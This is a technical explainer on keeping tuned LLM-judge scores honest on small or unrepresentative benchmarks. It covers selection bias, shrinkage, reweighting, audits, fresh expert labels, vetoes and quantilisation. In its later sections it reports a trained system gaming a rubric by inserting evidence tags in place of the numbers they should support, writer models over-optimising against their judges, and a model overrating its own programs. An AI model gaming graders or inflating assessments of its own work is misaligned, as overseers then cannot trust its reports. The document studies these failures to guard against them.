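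4. Otherwise, display the old number again.

A developer whose version fails therefore doesn't learn whether it nearly succeeded or did badly.

Limiting the answers helps because the uniform bound from earlier has to cover every version of a judge that some sequence of answers could have led to. Suppose a developer writes 50 versions, each of which may depend on the answers to the previous ones. The table gives the margin of error, in percentage points, that holds for all the possible versions at once in 95% of samples.

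| What the developer learns after each version | 100 held-out items | 1,000 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 50 are written | 19 | 6 |
| Whether it passed, with at most three passes in all | 28 | 9 |
| The best accuracy so far, in steps of 5 points from 70% | 34 | 11 |
| Whether it passed, with no limit on passes | 44 | 14 |
| Its exact score | over 100 | 41 |

The third row is for the Ladder, whose displayed number can be off by a further 5 points because of the step size. Restricting the answers turns a useless guarantee into a rough one with 1,000 items, but with 100 items no method that answers after each version gives a useful guarantee.

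Blum and Hardt prove a more general result that assumes nothing about the starting score. After $k$ versions, the probability that the displayed error differs from the true error of the best version by more than $\epsilon+\eta$ is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-2\epsilon^2n+\left(\tfrac1\eta+2\right)\ln\tfrac{4k}{\eta}+1\right).$$

For 50 versions and a total error of 10 points, bringing this probability down to 5% takes about 32,000 items, even with a well-chosen step size. With the best step size, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of $n$, so halving it takes about eight times as many items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items must also grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The same should apply if several developers tune against one held-out set, each with a separate display, and then share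 what they learn.

The Ladder also has some experimental support. When Blum and Hardt simulated a deliberate attack on the leaderboard, a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size gave only slightly biased estimates, while Kaggle's usual method rapidly lost accuracy as submissions increased. On real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the two methods produced leaderboards that did not differ significantly. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so this result shows only that the Ladder did no harm there.

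A developer with 100 held-out items can still use a rule of thumb and accept a new version only if it scores more than 5 percentage points above the current one. If the new version is no more accurate, and only one of the two is right on 15% of items, it has about an 8% chance of passing by luck. A developer who tries many versions would eventually accept one that is no better. By comparison, Wahi's program keeps any approved change that does not lower the pass rate on the tuning cases, so it can keep changes that improve nothing.

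### Fewer candidates and a higher bar

Testing fewer settings reduces the effect of luck, but the reduction has to be drastic. If the candidates are independent, cutting a grid from 3,125 settings to 1,000 lowers the expected excess only from 3.55 to 3.24 standard errors, while cutting it to three lowers the excess to 0.85. A developer could, for example, compare equal weights, the current weights and one alternative suggested by an expert, provided that nobody used the benchmark to choose the three.

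The one-standard-error rule allows a larger set of candidate weights, but selects the simplest candidate whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. On 50 examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points. If the best fitted weights score 80% and equal weights score 76%, the rule selects equal weights.

The usual rule can be too strict when the candidates are similar. If they disagree on only 4% of cases, the difference between their scores has a standard error of at most 2.8 points, so a 4-point lead is stronger evidence than the rule allows for. In such cases, the developer should use the standard error of the difference. The rule also requires ranking the candidates by simplicity, which is hard to do for written instructions. Treating the current version as the simplest is a practical substitute.

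Zhu and colleagues tested a related guard in their simulations of developers with very few labels. The developer starts with a preset type of weighted sum. The search may replace it only if a candidate's estimated error plus one standard error is below the preset method's error minus one standard error. The table shows the average test error over 12 random splits.

| Dataset | Labels | Preset method | Search without the guard | Search with the guard |
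|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena100K | 16 | 0.2670 | 0.2671 | 0.2686 |
| Arena100K | 64 | 0.2399 | 0.2467 | 0.2427 |
| LLMBar | 16 | 0.2600 | 0.2541 | 0.2560 |
| LLMBar | 64 | 0.2053 | 0.2135 | 0.2051 |
| RewardBench | 16 | 0.0340 | 0.0406 | 0.0340 |
| RewardBench | 64 | 0.0251 | 0.0323 | 0.0275 |
| SummEval | 16 | 0.0664 | 0.0781 | 0.0664 |
| SummEval | 64 | 0.0513 | 0.0530 | 0.0518 |

The guard lowered the search's error in six of the eight comparisons, but the guarded search beat the preset method only twice, once by just 0.0002. On two of the datasets, the guarded search also replaced the preset method more often with 16 labels than with 64, although a guard should allow fewer replacements when there is less evidence. This is probably because 16 labels are too few to estimate a standard error reliably. With so little data, keeping the preset method without searching seems to work about as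 well.

### Limits on the weights

A developer can also restrict how far the weights move. Romitelli keeps each weight between 0.05 and 0.50 and then rescales them, but he does not say whether the limits apply before or after the rescaling. If they apply before, the final weights can fall outside that range. A signal at 0.50 takes 71% of the score when the other four are at 0.05, and a signal at 0.05 gets only 2.4% when the other four are at 0.50. Keeping every share at or below 50% with a floor of 0.05 would require lowering the cap on the raw weights to 0.20.

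Missing signals loosen the limits further, because the calibrator drops them and rescales the rest. If two of the four light signals are missing for a clip, the heavy signal's share rises from 71% to 83%. Even if the limits apply after the first rescaling, a signal with 50% of the score can reach 67% when the other four have 12.5% each and two of them are missing. The calibrator could prevent this by applying the cap again for each clip, or by sending clips with too many missing signals to a person.

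Limiting the weights also does not limit influence unless the signals vary by similar amounts. A signal with half the weight and a standard deviation of 0.02 moves the score by about 0.01, while one with an eighth of the weight and a standard deviation of 0.20 moves it by 0.025. Putting the signals on a common scale first makes the limits more meaningful. The limits will still do harm if the best weights lie outside them, for example if one signal is worthless or should count negatively.

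Wahi applies a similar restriction to written instructions. In each round, an automatic check rejects any change that edits more than two instructions or adds more than one example. A language model also looks for passages of about ten or more words copied from a tuning case. The automatic check rejected two changes for adding too many examples, but the rewriting model had been told it could add three, so the rejections are better evidence that the rules conflicted than that the check prevented overfitting.

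### Shrinking fitted weights towards equal weights

Shrinkage is a gentler restriction. It moves each fitted weight part of the way towards the average of all the weights. If $\hat\beta_i$ is a fitted weight and $\bar\beta$ the average, the new weight is

$$\bar\beta+c\,(\hat\beta_i-\bar\beta),$$

where $c=1$ keeps the fitted weights and $c=0$ makes them equal. Ridge regression does something similar by adding a penalty for large weights, although its usual form shrinks them towards zero.

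The best value of $c$ depends on how much the true weights differ. For uncorrelated signals on a common scale, let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true weights and $\sigma$ the standard error of each fitted weight. Averaging the fitted and equal weights ($c=0.5$) is more accurate than using the fitted weights when $\tau$ is below $1.73\sigma$, and more accurate than using equal weights when $\tau$ is above $0.58\sigma$. If five such signals explain 30% of the variance in quality and the developer has 50 examples, $\sigma$ is about 0.12. The average is then more accurate than either set of weights alone if $\tau$ is between about 0.07 and 0.20.

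Zhu and colleagues found that shrinkage helped a method that was overfitting. They replaced their lookup tables with a weighted sum plus a correction for each pattern of verdicts, and shrank the correction when a pattern had few labels. On LLMBar, with 300 labels, this lowered the error from 0.203 to 0.183, but the weighted sum alone did equally well. Across the four datasets, the corrected version did better than the weighted sum only on RewardBench, by 0.0004.

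A developer rarely knows $\tau$ and so usually estimates the amount of shrinkage from the same small sample. Riley and colleagues objected to this in 2021 in work on clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk from several measurements. They argued that small samples give poor estimates of the penalty as well as the weights, so penalised methods can be least reliable on the small samples that most need them.

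The example of the five signals shows how serious this is. If $\tau=\sigma$, the best value of $c$ is 0.5. A standard formula estimates it as

$$\hat c=1-\frac{2\sigma^2}{\sum_i(\hat\beta_i-\bar\beta)^2}.$$

With normally distributed weights and errors, this estimate averages exactly 0.5, but it falls below 0.06 in a tenth of samples and above 0.87 in another tenth. Of two developers with the same kind of data, one could therefore use nearly equal weights while the other hardly shrinks them at all.

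Even a poorly estimated penalty helps on average. In this example, the total squared error of the five weights averages $5\sigma^2$ without shrinkage, $4\sigma^2$ with the estimated $\hat c$, and $3\sigma^2$ with the best $c$. A classical result dating back to Charles Stein and Willard James guarantees this kind of improvement for any true weights, provided there are at least four and their errors are independent and equally large.

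Both sides can be right, because the reply concerns the average over many samples, while a developer has only one. For a small benchmark, it is safer to fix $c$ in advance, for example at 0.5, and to check how much the final weights change when the examples are resampled. Fixing $c$ removes the error in estimating it, but the fixed value can still be a bad choice if the true weights differ greatly.

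### Weights based on the judge's consistency

Another way to avoid searching is to give more weight to the verdicts a judge is more confident in. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for judges that answer a list of yes-or-no criteria. The researchers ask the judge about each criterion in six differently worded prompts and take the majority verdict. They then use about 2,000 labelled verdicts, from 200 user requests, to turn the level of agreement into a weight.

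For each labelled verdict, the method calculates the share of the six answers that were wrong. A new verdict's weight is roughly the proportion of labelled verdicts whose share of wrong answers was at least as large as the new verdict's share of dissenting answers. A unanimous verdict has no dissenting answers, so its weight before rescaling is always 1. If the judge was unanimous and right on 80% of the labelled verdicts, a five-to-one verdict has a weight of about 0.20.

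This largely avoids fitting chance, because six answers can split in only four ways and there are just three numbers to estimate from the labels. With 2,000 independent labels, each number would have a standard error of about one percentage point or less. The real error is probably larger, since verdicts on the same request tend to be alike, but the risk of fitting chance is still much lower than with a separate weight for every criterion.

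The method beat equal weights by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points in all 15 combinations of three judges and five benchmarks. The labels came from a different collection of examples than the tests, so the gains held across at least one change of source. Part of the gain came from taking a majority vote over six prompts. Ties, which earned half credit, may explain another part, because equal weights on a short list of criteria often produce ties that unequal weights would break.

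A consistent verdict can still be wrong or unimportant. Pan and colleagues prove that a correct verdict will seldom get a very low weight, but note that a wrong one may get a high weight. If the judge makes the same mistake in all six prompts, the method gives that mistake full weight. The method can also favour a trivial formatting check over a vital but subjective safety question, because the judge answers the formatting question more consistently.

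### A skewed benchmark can pass every check

These safeguards miss the problem in the earlier example, where polish goes with quality on the benchmark but not in actual use. In a held-out set of 1,000 items from the benchmark's source, the fitted score would correlate with quality at about 0.92, give or take 0.01. Nested cross-validation would give a similar result. Thresholdout would show that the training and held-out averages match, and the Ladder would accept the fitted weights as a real improvement on the noisy reading of quality.

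Restricting the weights helps only partly. The next table puts both signals on a common scale before applying each restriction.

| Rule | Correlation with quality on the benchmark | Correlation in the target distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| No signal above 71% of the weight | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Halfway between fitted and equal weights | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Equal weights | 0.89 | 0.50 |
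| Noisy reading alone | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The restrictions do some good here only because the search happened to favour the signal that fails in use.

The guarantees do not cover this case either. Blum and Hardt assume that the held-out items are drawn independently from the distribution of interest, and Pan and colleagues assume that the labelled examples are statistically interchangeable with the new ones.

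## Safeguards against an unrepresentative benchmark

A held-out set shares any bias in the benchmark's source, so it cannot reveal a transfer gap. To find one, a developer needs information from outside the benchmark.

| Safeguard | What it adds to the benchmark | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage check | A list of the kinds of case in the target distribution | Arithmetic only |
| Reweighting | The share of each kind in the target distribution | A proof for kinds that are present, and a failed test on written answers |
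| Choosing for the worst group | The kinds, but not their shares | Tests on image and text classifiers |
| Audit | Labels for some cases from each new setting | Tests in which a language model supplied most of the labels |
| Fresh labels during training | Labels for the newest outputs | Two tasks with a language model as the expert |
| Reference items and an outside judge | A few trusted answers and a second opinion | Three tasks |
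| Fixed signs, vetoes, abstention and quantilisation | Knowledge of what matters and what could go wrong | Mostly advice and theory |

### Checking coverage

A coverage check starts with a list of the kinds of case the judgement function will be used on. The developer can compile this list from logs of real requests, from complaints and from people who know the field, and then count the benchmark items of each kind.

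Even a random sample of real cases can fail this check. If one kind of case makes up 5% of the target distribution, a random sample of 30 will contain at most one example of it about 55% of the time.

Each signal also has to vary within each kind of item. Suppose every factual answer in a benchmark is short and every explanation is long. The fitted weight on length can then only reflect which kind of answer the labellers rated higher, not whether a longer answer to the same question is better. Each kind needs both good and bad items for the same reason.

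Unlabelled items from actual use can reveal some faults in a benchmark. In the earlier example of polish, the two signals have a correlation of 0.64 on the benchmark and 0 in use, and 50 such items would be enough to reveal the difference. But they would not reveal a change in people's opinion of the same items.

### Reweighting the items

A developer who finds that one kind of example is rare may add more of them. This distorts the proportions, as Google's suggested mix of 10 passes and 20 failures does. Reweighting corrects the proportions afterwards.

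Let $p_g$ be the share of kind $g$ in the benchmark, $q_g$ its share in the target distribution, and $A_g(w)$ the accuracy of candidate $w$ on that kind. If the benchmark's items of each kind resemble the target's items of the same kind, then

$$A_{\text{target}}(w)=\sum_g q_g A_g(w)=\sum_g p_g\,\frac{q_g}{p_g}\,A_g(w).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the benchmark in which each item of kind $g$ counts $q_g/p_g$ times. Statisticians call these ratios importance weights. Importance weights apply to items, whereas the weights in a judgement function apply to signals.

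Suppose a benchmark has 95 items of kind A and 5 of kind B, while the target distribution has equal numbers of each. To match the target, each item of kind A counts $0.50/0.95\approx0.53$ times and each item of kind B counts $0.50/0.05=10$ times. The table compares two candidates.

| Candidate | Correct on A (of 95) | Correct on B (of 5) | Plain accuracy | Reweighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
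| First | 86 | 2 | 88% | 65% |
| Second | 78 | 4 | 82% | 81% |

Reweighting reverses the choice, but it does so on the strength of two items of kind B. The usual measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size. For importance weights $v_1$ to $v_n$ it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum v_i\right)^2}{\sum v_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{95\times0.526^2+5\times10^2}\approx19.$$

The 100 labels therefore give a score about as precise as 19 labels drawn evenly from the two kinds would. At a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the score rises from 4.6 points to 10.5. With 20 independent candidates, the winner's expected excess rises from about 9 points to about 20, so reducing the transfer gap this way widens the selection gap.

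The best remedy is to label more items of the rare kind. Another 45 items of kind B would raise the effective sample size from 19 to 131, while achieving the same increase from the original source would take about 590 more items.

If a kind is absent, $p_g$ is zero and the ratio is undefined. In practice, the developer's program would leave that kind out of the sum. The effective sample size does not reveal the omission, because it measures only how evenly the importance weights are spread. A hundred equally weighted items have an effective sample size of 100, however many kinds are missing.

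Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran into this problem with written answers in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They tried to estimate how well several configurations of a language model would do, using only answers logged from another configuration. They weighted each logged answer by how much more likely the new configuration was to write it than the original one. For three of the four configurations, the effective sample size was below 1% of the number of logged answers. Smoothing the importance weights raised it to between 82% and 95%, but the method still ranked only 47% of pairs of configurations correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

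Landesberg and Narayan give two reasons but could not separate their effects. First, the probabilities were unreliable. The fourth configuration was a copy of the original, so its effective sample size should have been 100%, but it was 26%. Second, few of the logged answers were typical of the other three configurations. They defined a typical range that covers 90% of a configuration's own answers, and only 19% to 49% of the logged answers fell within it.

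They also prove a limit on what reweighting can do. If a group of cases makes up a share $\alpha$ of the target and $\beta$ of a benchmark of $n$ items, the standard error of the reweighted score is at least

$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome within the group. For kind B in the example, this comes to 10.2 points, so the five items of kind B account for nearly all of the 10.5-point error. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the limit grows without bound.

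A developer may still be able to reweight by a few broad kinds of request despite the failed test, because there are far fewer kinds than possible answers and the developer can count the kinds directly. But this would not fix the polish example unless the kinds separated polished good work from polished bad work.

### Choosing for the worst group

Often a developer knows the kinds of case but not their proportions. One option is to pick the candidate whose lowest accuracy on any kind is highest:

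$$\hat w=\arg\max_w\,\min_g A_g(w).$$

In the example, the first candidate's lowest accuracy is 40% and the second's is 80%, so the rule picks the second. If those figures were the true accuracies, the second candidate would be right at least 80% of the time on any mixture of A and B. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds missing from the list.

In 2020, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues applied this rule to training neural networks. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most of the waterbirds in the training photographs appeared against water, so a network could do well by looking at the background. The rule alone did little for large networks, because they could fit every training example perfectly. But it raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks when combined with strong penalties on the network's parameters or with stopping the training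 early.

Badr Idrissi and colleagues reported in 2022 that simply training on equal numbers from each group, or reweighting the groups, did about as well as more elaborate methods like this one. They also found that knowing the groups mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. A weight search is a choice of that sort, although neither study tested judgement functions.

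The rule depends heavily on the smallest groups, whose scores are the noisiest. Suppose one candidate is truly 80% accurate on kind B and another 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On five items, the worse candidate will score higher 14% of the time and tie 21% of the time. On 50 items, it will tie or score higher less than 2% of the time.

Testing more kinds of item adds to the noise. If a judge's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten kinds, and it is tested on ten items of each, its lowest score will average about 59%. A developer could mistake this for a serious weakness on one kind. Shrinking each kind's score towards the overall average, especially for kinds with few items, would reduce such false alarms.

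The rule can also give too much influence to a group that no candidate can judge well. If the labels for one group are close to random, every candidate will score about 50% on it, and luck on that group will decide which candidate is chosen. Comparing each candidate with the current judgement function, group by group, partly avoids this, because a group that is hard for every candidate then doesn't count against any of them.

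### Auditing with new labels

The most direct check is to label some cases from actual use. Suppose a judge is 84% accurate on new items from the benchmark's source and 70% accurate in use. A random sample of 50 labelled cases from use will show a statistically significant drop about two times in three, and a sample of 100 about nine times in ten.

Landesberg and Narayan turn this check into a routine for correcting a judge's scores. It works as follows:

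1. Score all the answers with a cheap judge, and get expensive, trusted labels for a small share of the answers from one starting configuration.
2. Fit a curve $f$ that turns the judge's score into the expected trusted label. The curve may never slope downwards, so a higher score can't mean a lower expected label. An optional extra stage takes the answer's length into account.
3. For each new configuration, user group or period, get 50 to 200 new trusted labels and calculate the average of the label minus the curve's prediction.
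4. If the average is close enough to zero, keep using the curve. Otherwise, refit it with labels from the new setting or decline to report an absolute score.

Step 3 works because the average difference equals the error in the corrected judge's overall score for the new setting. Developers can therefore test a claim they usually take on trust.

They tried the routine on 4,961 requests from Chatbot Arena, with answers from five configurations of Meta's Llama models. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels at about 16 times the cost. The curve, fitted on answers from the starting configuration, passed the audit for the copy, for a version with different instructions and for a larger model. It failed for a configuration instructed to write poor and confusing answers, which the corrected judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

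On average, correcting the scores with the curve and answer length raised the share of configuration pairs ranked correctly from 90.9% to 94.4%. Absolute scores improved more, with the curve alone cutting the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023. The 95% confidence intervals from the raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. After correction, with an allowance for uncertainty in the curve, they contained it about 95% of the time.

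The one failure the audit found in this test was easy to detect because the error was so large, at 0.31. If the differences between label and prediction have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit with 50 labels has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.08. With 200 labels, it has the same chance of detecting an error of 0.04. A pass on 50 labels therefore doesn't rule out an error large enough to reverse a close comparison. The audit did find one subtler fault in a separate test on programming tasks, where GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by an average of 0.065 compared with the true results from unit tests.

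An audit can also miss errors that cancel out. A judge that overrates landscapes by 0.2 and underrates dialogue by 0.2 will pass if the two are equally common. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this and recommend separate tests for subgroups and score ranges, each of which needs its own labels. Their main results also use GPT-5's verdicts in place of people's, so they show that a cheap model's scores can track an expensive model's, but not that either tracks what users want.

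An unrepresentative benchmark can also distort the correction. Suppose a judge passes 70% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. If half of the labelled answers are good, an answer that passes has a 70% chance of being good. If 30% are good, that chance is 50%. The curve reflects the proportion in the labelled set, even when it is applied to a setting with a different proportion. In another experiment, the truly preferred answer came first in about 51% of test pairs. The estimates were 0.14 too low when the researchers fitted the curve on labels where the preferred answer came first in 30% of pairs, and 0.14 too high when it came first in 70%.

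An older correction from medical screening avoids this fault. If the judge passes a share $s$ of good answers and rejects a share $r$ of bad ones, and passes a share $\hat p$ of all answers, the estimated share of good answers is

$$\frac{\hat p+r-1}{s+r-1}.$$

With $s=r=0.7$ and $\hat p=0.58$, this gives 0.70, whatever proportions the labelled sample had. Its bias stayed below 0.007 on average in the same experiment. But the result is noisy, because dividing by 0.4 turns a one-point error in $\hat p$ into a 2.5-point error. When the proportions did match, the typical error was 0.032, compared with 0.009 for the curve. The older correction also assumes that $s$ and $r$ are the same in both settings, which would be false for a judge that relied on polish.

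Like any held-out set, the audit labels lose their value once the developer has tuned on them, so the next audit needs new ones.

### Fresh labels when the outputs change

Training a language model on a judge's scores changes the answers that the judge has to score, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied whether new expert labels could keep such a judge accurate. In one task, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both tasks, the judge was the same model as the writer.

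In the first method, the researchers changed the judge only by rewriting its instructions. They trained the writer for 50 steps, got the expert's scores for about 100 new answers, and continued unless the expert's average had clearly fallen. A fall meant that the writer had over-optimised, raising its scores from the judge while doing worse at the real goal. The researchers then paused training, collected written feedback from the expert on the newest answers, rewrote the judge's instructions and resumed.

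They measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. On stories, training on an unmodified judge achieved 8% of that improvement, and the method with rewritten instructions achieved up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert labels than direct training. Nearly all of the gain came by the end of the first rewrite. On research plans, the method did no better than the unmodified judge, which achieved 39%. The method used most of its expert labels to detect over-optimisation and choose between versions of the instructions, rather than to teach the judge.

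The second method worked better. The researchers fine-tuned the judge on the expert's full written assessments and updated it every few hundred steps, without waiting for over-optimisation. On research plans, this achieved the full improvement with a tenth of the expert labels. On stories, it needed a third of the labels for the full improvement, and as few as a twentieth for about 80% of it.

The best results therefore don't depend on stopping at the right moment. They also don't isolate the benefit of fresh labels, because the fine-tuned judges also received more labels than the prompted ones. A judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores gives clearer evidence on freshness. Each update sharply improved its agreement with the expert on the latest answers, but within about 200 steps the writer had over-optimised again, as training produced answers that the new labels didn't cover.

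Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a language model's opinions are probably more predictable than a human expert's. Their results matter most for a judge that helps train another model. A pipeline that only picks among finished clips has a milder version of the problem, because the highest-scoring clips differ from the average clip. A developer should therefore label some of the clips the judge picked, as well as a random sample.

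### A metric tied to ten reference items

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, tested a search that has very few labels but plenty of unlabelled outputs. It combines small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of fault, such as a program that crashes. The benchmark is ten items with trusted reference answers, five of them clear failures and five clean. The search favours a combination $e$ with a high value of

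$$A_{\text{ref}}(e)\times A_{\text{unl}}(e)^{w}-\lambda\,C(e).$$

Here $A_{\text{ref}}$ is agreement with the ten labels, $A_{\text{unl}}$ is agreement with the majority of detectors on the unlabelled outputs, $C$ is the size of the combination, and $w$ and $\lambda$ are small constants. The middle term covers a wider range of cases, so a combination that fits the ten items but behaves erratically elsewhere scores lower. The result is evaluated on a held-out set.

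The resulting metrics graded practice attempts for a system that writes advice for a language model and keeps the advice that helps. On programming, database queries and report writing, the system improved 88% to 110% as much with these metrics as it did with true results or the best available rubric. This improvement is poor evidence that the metrics were accurate. The database metric agreed with the true results only 50% of the time. Without the safeguards that tied the report metric to its reference items, that metric passed 94% to 100% of what it graded, and the system improved just as much.

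The reference items kept the metric from becoming useless as a grader. With the safeguards in place, the report metric's agreement with the held-out set was about 84%. Using only four, six or eight of the ten reference items gave similar results. This suggests that a few clear examples can rule out an empty metric, but it doesn't show what happens when all ten come from the wrong kind of case.

In the database task, how well the metrics agreed with the true results depended heavily on the mix of failures. At first, most failures were queries that would not run, and the search found metrics that agreed with the true results 85% of the time. After the researchers gave the language model better descriptions of the databases, its remaining failures were mostly queries that ran but returned the wrong values. Few detectors could catch those, and agreement fell to 50%.

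The system also gamed the rubric in the report task. The rubric counted tags that pointed to evidence, and the system learned to write the tag in place of the number it was supposed to support. The rubric score rose, but a stronger language model, used as an outside judge, preferred the original reports in 88% of the pairs where it had a clear preference. Zhang and colleagues added a detector for missing numbers, which cut the share of such tags from about 30% to 1%.

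The outside judge still preferred the original reports almost as often. It penalized the raw tags, although the task required them. Once its instructions explained the format, it preferred the new reports in 77% of decided pairs, compared with 52% for the reports from before the repair. An outside judge adds new information, but it can also introduce mistakes about what the task requires.

### Adding tasks that nobody listed

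Coverage checks and audits by subgroup need a list of the kinds of task to check, and some kinds will be missing from it. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, study this problem mathematically, with an evaluator and a company that trains its model to do well on the evaluator's tests. In their setup, some tasks matter to society but are unknown to the evaluator, and the company may know about some of them.

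If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the company has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed published list can guarantee the best outcome when tasks are missing from it. The evaluator can do better by drawing a task at random and keeping the choice secret. The company then prepares for every task it thinks might come up, including tasks the evaluator never thought of.

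The secret leaks as the company sees more tests. Suppose the company knows all $N$ tasks and starts with accurate beliefs about their importance. After it has seen $m$ test tasks, society's loss is at most

$$\frac{4Bm}{m+N},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference in score on any task. The loss can never exceed $B$ in any case, so the guarantee is empty once $m$ reaches a third of $N$. With 300 tasks and ten in each test, that takes ten tests. Shorter tests leak less but give noisier scores, since the variance of a score is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tasks.

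Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can recover the right incentives in the long run by continually adding tasks that outside feedback reveals. They illustrate the trade-offs with a partly artificial experiment based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, but have not tested the scheme on real companies.

Secrecy works in this model only because the company guesses what the test will contain. A grid search over weights makes no such guesses, so hiding tasks from it would not produce weights that suit those tasks. Adding newly discovered tasks to the benchmark helps in both cases. For a judgement function, these tasks can come from user complaints and overturned verdicts.

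### Limits from outside the data

A developer can also fix parts of the judgement function without consulting the benchmark. The simplest way is to fix the sign of a weight. If everyone agrees that more factual errors make an answer worse, the search should not be able to reward errors. Landesberg and Narayan impose a similar limit when they forbid their curve to slope downwards. Their theory shows that a correct restriction can only reduce uncertainty, while a wrong one introduces bias. Dawes's equal weights also did well with signs that experts had chosen, which is indirect evidence for fixing signs. Fixing the sign is unsafe for a signal such as length, which Cao and colleagues found to have opposite effects in different datasets. It would not have helped with polish either, since the right weight there was zero.

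A veto rejects an item for one serious fault, however well it scores otherwise. Without a veto, a clip that scores 1 on four signals and 0 on safety averages 0.8 under equal weights and could easily pass. The developer sets the veto in advance, so it doesn't depend on the benchmark containing harmful examples.

A veto needs a reliable detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If one item in a thousand is harmful, only about 4% of the flagged items will be harmful, so it may be better to send them to a person than to reject them. Adding more vetoes causes more false alarms. Ten independent vetoes that each flag 2% of good items would reject 18% of them. Many of the metrics that Zhang and colleagues evolved fail an output if any detector finds a fault, but their experiments don't compare this rule with a weighted sum of the same detectors.

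The judge can abstain on unfamiliar cases, giving no verdict and passing them to a person. The detectors of Zhang and colleagues can abstain, and Landesberg and Narayan decline to report absolute scores when too many of the judge's scores fall outside the range their labels covered. Neither paper measures how much abstention helps by itself. Checking each signal's range separately also misses cases where only the combination of values is unusual. In the polish example, a badly reasoned but highly polished answer could have ordinary values on both signals.

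Quantilisation limits how strictly a score selects among options. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 in her work on AI safety. The developer picks at random from a top-scoring share $q$ of the items, such as the best 10%, instead of taking the item with the highest score. No item is then more than $1/q$ times as likely to be selected as it would be in a purely random choice. This holds even if the developer knows nothing about the judge's errors.

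Suppose one clip in 10,000 has a flaw that gives it a huge score. A pipeline that always picks the highest-scoring of 100 clips will choose a flawed one about once in 100 times. If it instead picks at random from the top ten, it will do so about once in 1,000 times, but the average quality of its picks will be lower. If the score were the noisy reading from the polish example, average quality would fall from 1.77 to about 1.22 standard deviations above the mean.

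That would be worthwhile if rare errors were disastrous, but not if the judge's errors were close to normal. Quantilisation can't correct a score that ranks items wrongly throughout, as the fitted polish score does. Gao and colleagues found that the true score can rise and then fall under stronger optimisation, which is a reason to stop short of the maximum. But they varied the number of answers and the amount of training, and did not test random picks from a top share.
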